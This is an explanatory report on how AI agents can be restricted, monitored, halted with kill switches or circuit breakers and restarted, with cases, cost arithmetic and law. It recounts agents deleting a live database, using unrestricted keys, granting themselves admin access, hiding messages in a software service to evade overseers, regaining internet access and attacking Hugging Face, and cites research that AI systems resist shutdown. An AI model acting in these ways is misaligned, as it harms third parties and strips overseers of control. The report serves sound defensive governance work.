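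An agent that answers billing questions, for example, might be allowed to read invoices but not change them. The limit has to be in the digital key or the software that carries out the action, not just in the model's instructions. Nannini and colleagues identify restricting agents outside the model as one of the specific challenges of making them comply with EU law. The key that the PocketOS agent found had no such restriction.

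Narrow permissions can fail when agents work together. If an agent is not allowed to make a payment, it may ask another agent that is, and the second agent may treat the request as a legitimate instruction. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Reid and colleagues recommend that an agent pass on only the authority a task needs, and that the system recheck authority at every sensitive step.

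Restrictions on an agent can also fail if it can write and run its own programs. In the code that Wang and Saxena examined, two designs ran model-written programs directly on the user's computer, without isolating them. A list of approved tools offers little protection if one of those tools can run any program. Testers can look for such gaps by taking the model's place and trying to get around the restrictions.

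### Action envelopes

Ghanem combines these limits in what he calls a pre-authorized action envelope. An accountable person decides in advance which actions a machine may take at full speed and within what bounds, and people check a sample of the actions afterwards. The Navy's Auto-Special doctrine for Aegis works similarly.

The test for including an action is different, however. No one can undo a missile strike, whereas Ghanem's envelope is for actions that the organization can reverse within a time it can tolerate. He applies it to AI systems that write, defend and test software:

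- A system may block a suspicious internet address by itself if the block expires automatically.
- It may disconnect a live server only if someone has tested that the connection can be restored automatically. Otherwise a person has to approve it.
- It may attack an isolated copy of a company's software to look for weaknesses, but needs approval to attack the live version.

Reversibility is the most important of five criteria. The others are how much harm a mistake would do, whether a person has time to review the action, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence the action. Ghanem treats the changes Replit made after its agent deleted a live database in 2025 as a minimal envelope. The company automatically separated development data from live data, improved its rollback function and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

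A refund that has already been paid would probably fail the test, because the company may not get its money back. A refund held for 45 minutes before payment passes, as long as someone checks it in that time. A delay can therefore make an otherwise irreversible action reversible.

But reversing an action does not always reverse its consequences. If a system blocks a customer's address for an hour, the customer may have gone elsewhere by the time the block expires. Whoever sets the system's limits has to account for such losses.

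Ghanem reports no experiment testing his proposal. He hypothesizes that checking a sample of actions inside a well-chosen envelope catches more mistakes than asking people to approve every action, at least when there are many actions. That seems likely, given how few dangerous commands the testers of Claude Code stopped late in a session, but Anthropic did not compare their approvals with sampling.

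### Harm that no count captures

Limiting how many actions an agent takes does little good if one action can do all the damage. The agent that sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police would have stayed within almost any rate limit, as would an agent that published a password in a single message.

The best way to limit an agent in advance is to restrict what it can access. Reid and colleagues describe a system in which an agent works with placeholders instead of customers' names and account numbers. A separate program replaces each placeholder with the real information only after checking that the recipient may see it. Because the agent never receives the real information, it cannot leak it. This is safer than telling the agent to be discreet. In research that Reid and colleagues cite, agents leaked private information in roughly 40 percent of meeting-summary tasks, despite explicit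 instructions about privacy.

Placeholders work for names and numbers, but they would not have prevented the false tip, which was harmful because of what it claimed. When an agent writes free text to outsiders, the options are often to have a person read it first or to block the agent from sending it.

### Small losses that add up

An agent can also do great harm without exceeding any limit. In the refund example, the hourly cap is $400 above the normal $600, so a fault could cost an extra $9,600 a day indefinitely. An agent could also get around the $100 cap by splitting a $500 refund into five. And if the company ran 50 copies of the agent, each with its own hourly cap, together they could pay out $50,000 an hour.

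Caps over longer periods help, because random variation matters less when the numbers are larger. If refunds arrive independently, the standard deviation of their number is about the square root of the average. A cap three standard deviations above normal would be

hourly: 20 + 3 × √20 ≈ 33 refunds

daily: 480 + 3 × √480 ≈ 546 refunds

At $30 each, 33 refunds an hour come to about $1,000, the cap in the example. Normal spending is $14,400 a day, so the daily cap of about $16,400 would limit the extra spending from a fault to about $2,000 a day instead of $9,600. A separate cap for each customer would catch split refunds, and a shared cap would cover all 50 agents.

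Harm that spreads across organizations is harder to cap. Reid and colleagues point out that many reasonable actions can together cause damage, with no single decisive step. They cite simulations in which language models shared a renewable resource, such as a fishery, and in most rounds quickly used it up. Only someone who can observe all the agents can set a useful limit in such a case, and often there is no such person.

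### Lost speed

Slowing agents down gives up some of the speed companies want from them, and in computer security a delay can also help an attacker. A system that waits for approval before disconnecting a computer may let a thief finish copying the data.

Ghanem replies that well-chosen envelopes allow more speed, because people no longer need to approve actions that are safe to reverse. He cites a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which automated systems had to find and repair software flaws without human help. They found 54 of 63 planted flaws and repaired 68 percent of those, at an average cost of about $152 per task. The contest shows what machines can do at full speed where mistakes do little harm, but mistakes in a company's live systems can do more harm.

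How much the limits reduce normal trading also depends on how tight they are. Without limits, agents based on Google's model traded 9.8 percent of their holdings in a calm hour in the simulated market. With the freeze and a cap of 300 shares, the number they already held, they traded 4.1 percent. With a cap of 600 shares, trading returned to 9.8 percent and the protection was almost as good. The freeze also stopped these agents an average of 2.4 times per calm hour, when there was no crash to prevent.

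### Limits that widen over time

Companies tend to loosen limits that get in the way, as Boeing did with MCAS and Citigroup did with one of its trading thresholds. When an agent has worked well for months, its owner has a good reason to raise its limits, even though the rare failure those limits guard against may not have happened yet.

The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, uses the term "governance drift" for a related problem, in which authority passes from people to machines by inertia. Its example is the investment firm Two Sigma, which settled SEC charges for $90 million in January 2025 after a researcher changed live trading models for nearly four years without adequate oversight. The case is about poor supervision of a person, but it shows how long unauthorized changes to an automated system can continue.

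Limits can also become too loose without anyone changing them. FMSB (2026), a standards body for financial markets, warns that the scale or novelty of AI uses could outpace specific guardrails. For example, a cap that was sensible for one refund agent may be much too high for 50.

Ghanem would treat every widening of an envelope as a formal decision, recorded under the name of the person who made it. This would help against drift but probably would not have been enough for MCAS. Boeing widened the limit on MCAS deliberately, but no one at the FAA could easily see what the change meant for the whole aircraft. The record therefore also needs a new calculation of the worst case. If the refund company raised its hourly cap to $5,000 and ran 50 agents, whoever signed the change should have to record that a fault could now cost $250,000 in an hour.

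## Can AI agents be stopped in the middle of a task?

People can usually stop an AI agent in the middle of a task if they control the computer it runs on or its access to a language model. It is harder to stop everything the agent has started, and to realize in time that the agent needs to be stopped. Advanced AI systems run on many computers at once, so they can't be stopped by unplugging just one, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

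Companies and lawmakers use the term "kill switch" for arrangements that stop very different things:

| What people stop | What they have to cut off | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Its process, its digital keys, its queued work and any agents it started | A half-finished task, and keys or programs it left elsewhere |
| All of a developer's or operator's agents | The computing behind the model, or every user's access to it | Customers without a service they depend on, and copies of the model on other people's computers |
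| A whole environment, such as a market | The actions of everyone in it, or of everyone above a threshold | Unfinished deals between the participants |

### Stopping one agent

Ending the program that carries an agent's commands to other software prevents the agent from choosing new actions, but actions it has already arranged may still go ahead. Suppose a customer-service agent issues a $100 refund every ten seconds, and the company holds each payment for 45 minutes. When a supervisor stops the agent, up to 270 refunds are still waiting. Unless someone cancels them too, the company will pay out as much as $27,000. Canceling all of them would stop legitimate refunds, so someone has to sort through the queue.

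The agent may also have passed work to other agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind proposal for networks of cooperating agents, recommends that the system track every process an agent starts or delegates. Without that record, a supervisor could stop one agent and leave its sub-agents running.

An agent may also keep its access after administrators shut it off. To use the kill switch from Okta, a company that manages logins, administrators manually disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the server that authorizes it. The agent then cannot get new tokens (temporary digital passes), but its existing tokens remain valid until they expire or an administrator revokes them. If a token lasts an hour, an agent that acts every ten seconds could take another 360 actions.

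MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells an Agent Kill Switch that works at a gateway between a company's agents and their language models. According to MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, a separate monitor flags risky behavior, such as leaking personal data. A person reviews the flags and either dismisses them or quarantines the agent. The gateway blocks requests carrying a quarantined agent's identity, and the reviewer can undo a mistaken quarantine within seconds. MuleSoft advertises that a person makes the decision and that a customer's other agents keep running. Axios reports that an operator can also halt a single request, a session or, in an emergency, a whole company account.

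The gateway cuts the agent off from its model, but a program that the agent has already started may not need the model and could keep running. The switch also works only on agents that the company has registered and whose traffic goes through the gateway, so a company cannot quarantine an agent it does not know about. In a survey of 306 security chiefs cited by MuleSoft, fewer than half could identify every agent in their organization. MuleSoft sells tools for finding agents, so it has an interest in that result.

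Research has found that AI systems sometimes resist being shut down (Gruetzemacher, 2026), so a kill switch should not depend on the agent's cooperation.

Stopping an agent completely does not remove what it has left behind. During OpenAI's tests in July 2026, a model in a separate run found a digital key left over from earlier agents' activity and used it to give itself administrator access, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

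### Stopping all of a developer's agents

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can stop every agent based on it by stopping inference, the computing that produces the model's outputs. OpenAI did this for part of its research after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused its most advanced models in all research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks.

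Stopping a model that customers rely on is more disruptive, so a developer needs milder options too. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a range of responses: blocking certain users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing features, banning some uses and shutting the model down. In one scenario, a company finds that people are using its model to run harmful agents, and cuts the number of requests each user can make per hour. It exempts customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services, and contacts other safety-critical customers to discuss switching to different systems. The exemption keeps essential services running, but it would also let a faulty agent at an exempt customer keep running at full speed.

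The *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Congressman Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would make some of these options mandatory. Large developers would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut a system down. The bill also asks regulators to consider requiring gradual measures, such as slowing a model or moving essential work to a backup or an earlier version.

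None of this works if the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) are public, because anyone can run a copy. O'Brien and colleagues call their restrictions "largely unenforceable" for such models. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security proposed the more drastic remedy of AI chips that stop working without a valid license. But according to Axios, this would require protecting the chips against tampering and getting the countries with access to them to cooperate.

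### Pausing a whole environment

A circuit breaker for agents would slow or stop activity across a shared system when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. Tomašev and colleagues propose one for markets in which agents buy services from each other. It would monitor volatility, sudden increases in transactions between agents, whether one group is taking an unusual share of resources, and how quickly agents are creating new tools.

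The response would depend on how serious the problem was. The system might begin by raising transaction costs or limiting how often the fastest agents can act, and in the worst case pause all non-essential activity. This makes it easier to act early, since slowing a few agents by mistake does much less harm than stopping them all. But Tomašev and colleagues propose this for large networks that do not exist yet, and they do not test it. The automatic freeze in Wang and Saxena's simulated market worked well, but it also interrupted agents when nothing was wrong.

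The Bank of England is considering whether financial markets need similar protection. In *Agents of change*, a speech given on June 30, Breeden (2026) raised the possibility of guardrails that would "limit or stop trading market-wide" if faulty AI models caused a market meltdown. This was a research question, not a plan. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to simulate what makes trading agents imitate each other, and Breeden said that work could also explore whether such guardrails are needed.

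Stock markets have circuit breakers that halt trading for everyone, whatever the cause. A halt aimed at AI could be less disruptive, because it might stop agents with a shared fault while other investors kept trading. South Korea's sidecar similarly suspends only program trading. But exchanges would have to know which orders depended on which model, and two firms' algorithms might use the same one. If agents had become the main buyers, stopping them would also make a fall worse. Agents that could predict the halt might also rush to sell before it, creating a new form of the magnet effect.

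In February, experts from finance and technology who advise the Bank of England discussed whether agents might make decisions too quickly for kill switches and circuit breakers to work as intended (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). Some also worried that shutting off one system could impede payments across the financial system. Stopping a payment network is unsafe because people and companies still need to pay each other.

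The group discussed the subject again in June. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for that meeting distinguish problems that spread within minutes, for example after an AI provider's outage, from shared errors that build up slowly and may be visible only when someone compares several firms. A circuit breaker might catch a sudden problem, but it would probably miss the slow errors because no single measurement would jump.

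### What should trigger a stop?

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that kill switches will always work for agents, because someone has to specify in advance what should trigger a shutdown, and agents often work in situations that no one foresaw. This objection is strong against a fixed list of dangerous events but weaker against general measures like those of Tomašev and colleagues, which can detect a disturbance without identifying its cause, as CME's Stop Logic did in 2010. A person can also still use a manual switch for a reason nobody had anticipated, although probably later than an automatic trigger would act.

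General measures are difficult to use because busy agents can look like faulty ones. Suppose a company's agents usually start 50 sub-agents an hour, but start 400 an hour when they test a new product. A threshold of 200 would interrupt every test. Raising it to 500 would let the tests run, but on an ordinary day a faulty agent could then start sub-agents at almost ten times the normal rate without triggering it.

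A threshold is much easier to set for something that should never happen. In many of the runs that preceded the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had not allowed its agents to communicate, so even one message between them would have been a warning. But the agents left their messages in a service meant for installing software, where OpenAI would have had to know to look.

AI systems can also monitor what agents write and do for signs of danger. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's present monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made this comparison already knowing what had happened, and a monitor may do less well on a new kind of attack. Monitoring also adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

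Anthropic's monitoring results are less encouraging. The company tested it on 40 simulated attacks designed for the purpose, with ten trials of each. According to Axios, the monitoring never caught half of the attacks and caught only 8 of them every time. It therefore caught the remaining 12 in between one and nine of their ten trials, so its average success rate in a single trial was somewhere between

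(8 + 12 × 0.1) ÷ 40 = 23 percent

and

(8 + 12 × 0.9) ÷ 40 = 47 percent

An automatic kill switch that relied on such a monitor would miss more than half of these attacks. The attacks were simulated, so the miss rate for ordinary mistakes could be quite different.

### Who gives the order?

A correct alert does not help if the people who receive it let the agents continue. On June 27, 2026, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, and staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board. According to Axios, the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. OpenAI began stopping the active test runs on July 19, 22 days after the alert.

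The decision in June may have seemed reasonable at the time, because tests of hacking ability were likely to produce some suspicious activity. A different team had seen an agent use the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant that sighting was. On the USS Gettysburg, too, reports of the danger did not lead to a prompt cease-fire order.

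For the most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Limit Up-Limit Down also pauses trading unless the problem clears in time, but it does so automatically, whereas OpenAI's staff must pause the activity themselves.

The company also aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble, so the whole process could take an hour. If 1,200 agents each acted every ten seconds, they would take 432,000 actions in that time. A shutdown within an hour could still have prevented much of the damage at Hugging Face, where the attack lasted for days, but it would be far too slow for a mistake like the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. OpenAI says it eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic for severe problems, while MuleSoft leaves the decision to a person. Automatic shutdown makes more sense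 where harm happens fast and stopping causes little disruption, but a person's judgment is more useful where a mistaken stop could cut off an essential service.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. This could help if a developer refused to act, but it would be much too slow as a first response. The secretary would first have to determine that a serious incident had occurred, such as an AI system interfering with its own shutdown or unintentionally causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime.

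The bill excludes incidents that take place in structured testing. Lawyers could therefore argue over whether it would have covered the Hugging Face attack, which began in a test but reached another company's systems.

### The stop function in EU law

The European Union's AI Act will require that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. High-risk systems include some used in education and the courts. The EU has postponed its rules for these systems until December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

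Many agents will fall outside the requirement, because being an agent does not in itself make a system high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues also point to a gap in the rules for high-risk systems. The provider must build in oversight measures or specify them for the company using the system to put in place, but that company has no clear duty to put them in place. It must still monitor the system and suspend it if the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

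The EU's rules for trading algorithms are more precise than the AI Act, since they require a firm to be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once. The AI Act covers too many kinds of systems to list what must be cancelled when each one is stopped. A technical standard could do that for a narrower group, such as payment agents. It could require that one command cancel pending payments, revoke digital keys and stop any sub-agents.

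Gardhouse and colleagues also object that a rollback, which restores a system to an earlier condition, needs a safe state to return to. After an irreversible action, such as publishing a password, there may not be one. But a stop can be useful even if it reverses nothing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face extended their access over several days, so stopping them partway would have limited the damage.

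### Restarting after a halt

Stock exchanges set the rules for restarting trading before they need to halt it. After a Limit Up-Limit Down pause, for example, trading resumes with an auction. AI agents need a similar step between stopping and returning to full speed.

Suppose 400 agents each take one action every four minutes, and a halt lasts 30 minutes. If their requests pile up during the halt and the system then releases them all, it will carry out 3,000 actions at once instead of the usual 100 a minute. Some of those requests will be out of date, and others may conflict. An operator could instead discard the outdated requests, resolve the conflicts and release the rest at the normal pace. The operator would also have to check what each agent had finished before the halt. Otherwise an agent might repeat a step, such as paying the same refund twice.

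Trading can resume through an auction without anyone finding out why it stopped. A five-second pause was enough for CME in 2010 because the market mainly needed buyers. A pause alone does much less for an AI agent that was getting around its restrictions, because the agent may well do the same thing again if it restarts with the same task and meets the same obstacle. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore allow full operation to resume only after someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

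OpenAI's restart in early July 2026 shows the danger of restarting agents too soon. The agents had used the software service that contained their message board so heavily that it went down. Security staff removed exposed keys and rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages, and the tests resumed. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not yet understand the wider implications of what the agents had been doing. By July 8 the agents had a new message board and had regained access to the internet.

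OpenAI restarted more cautiously after the Hugging Face attack, examining each type of work separately and letting it resume only under stronger controls. In mid-August, its largest planned training run and many runs involving its Astra model were still paused. OpenAI has also set clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Separating those powers could be useful because a company may want to let many people stop an agent but only a few restart it.

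In another case, OpenAI paused access to a model after staff noticed unwanted behavior during limited internal use. The company wrote new tests based on that behavior, improved the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under monitoring. It needed new tests because the earlier ones had missed the problem, so passing them again would have proved very little.
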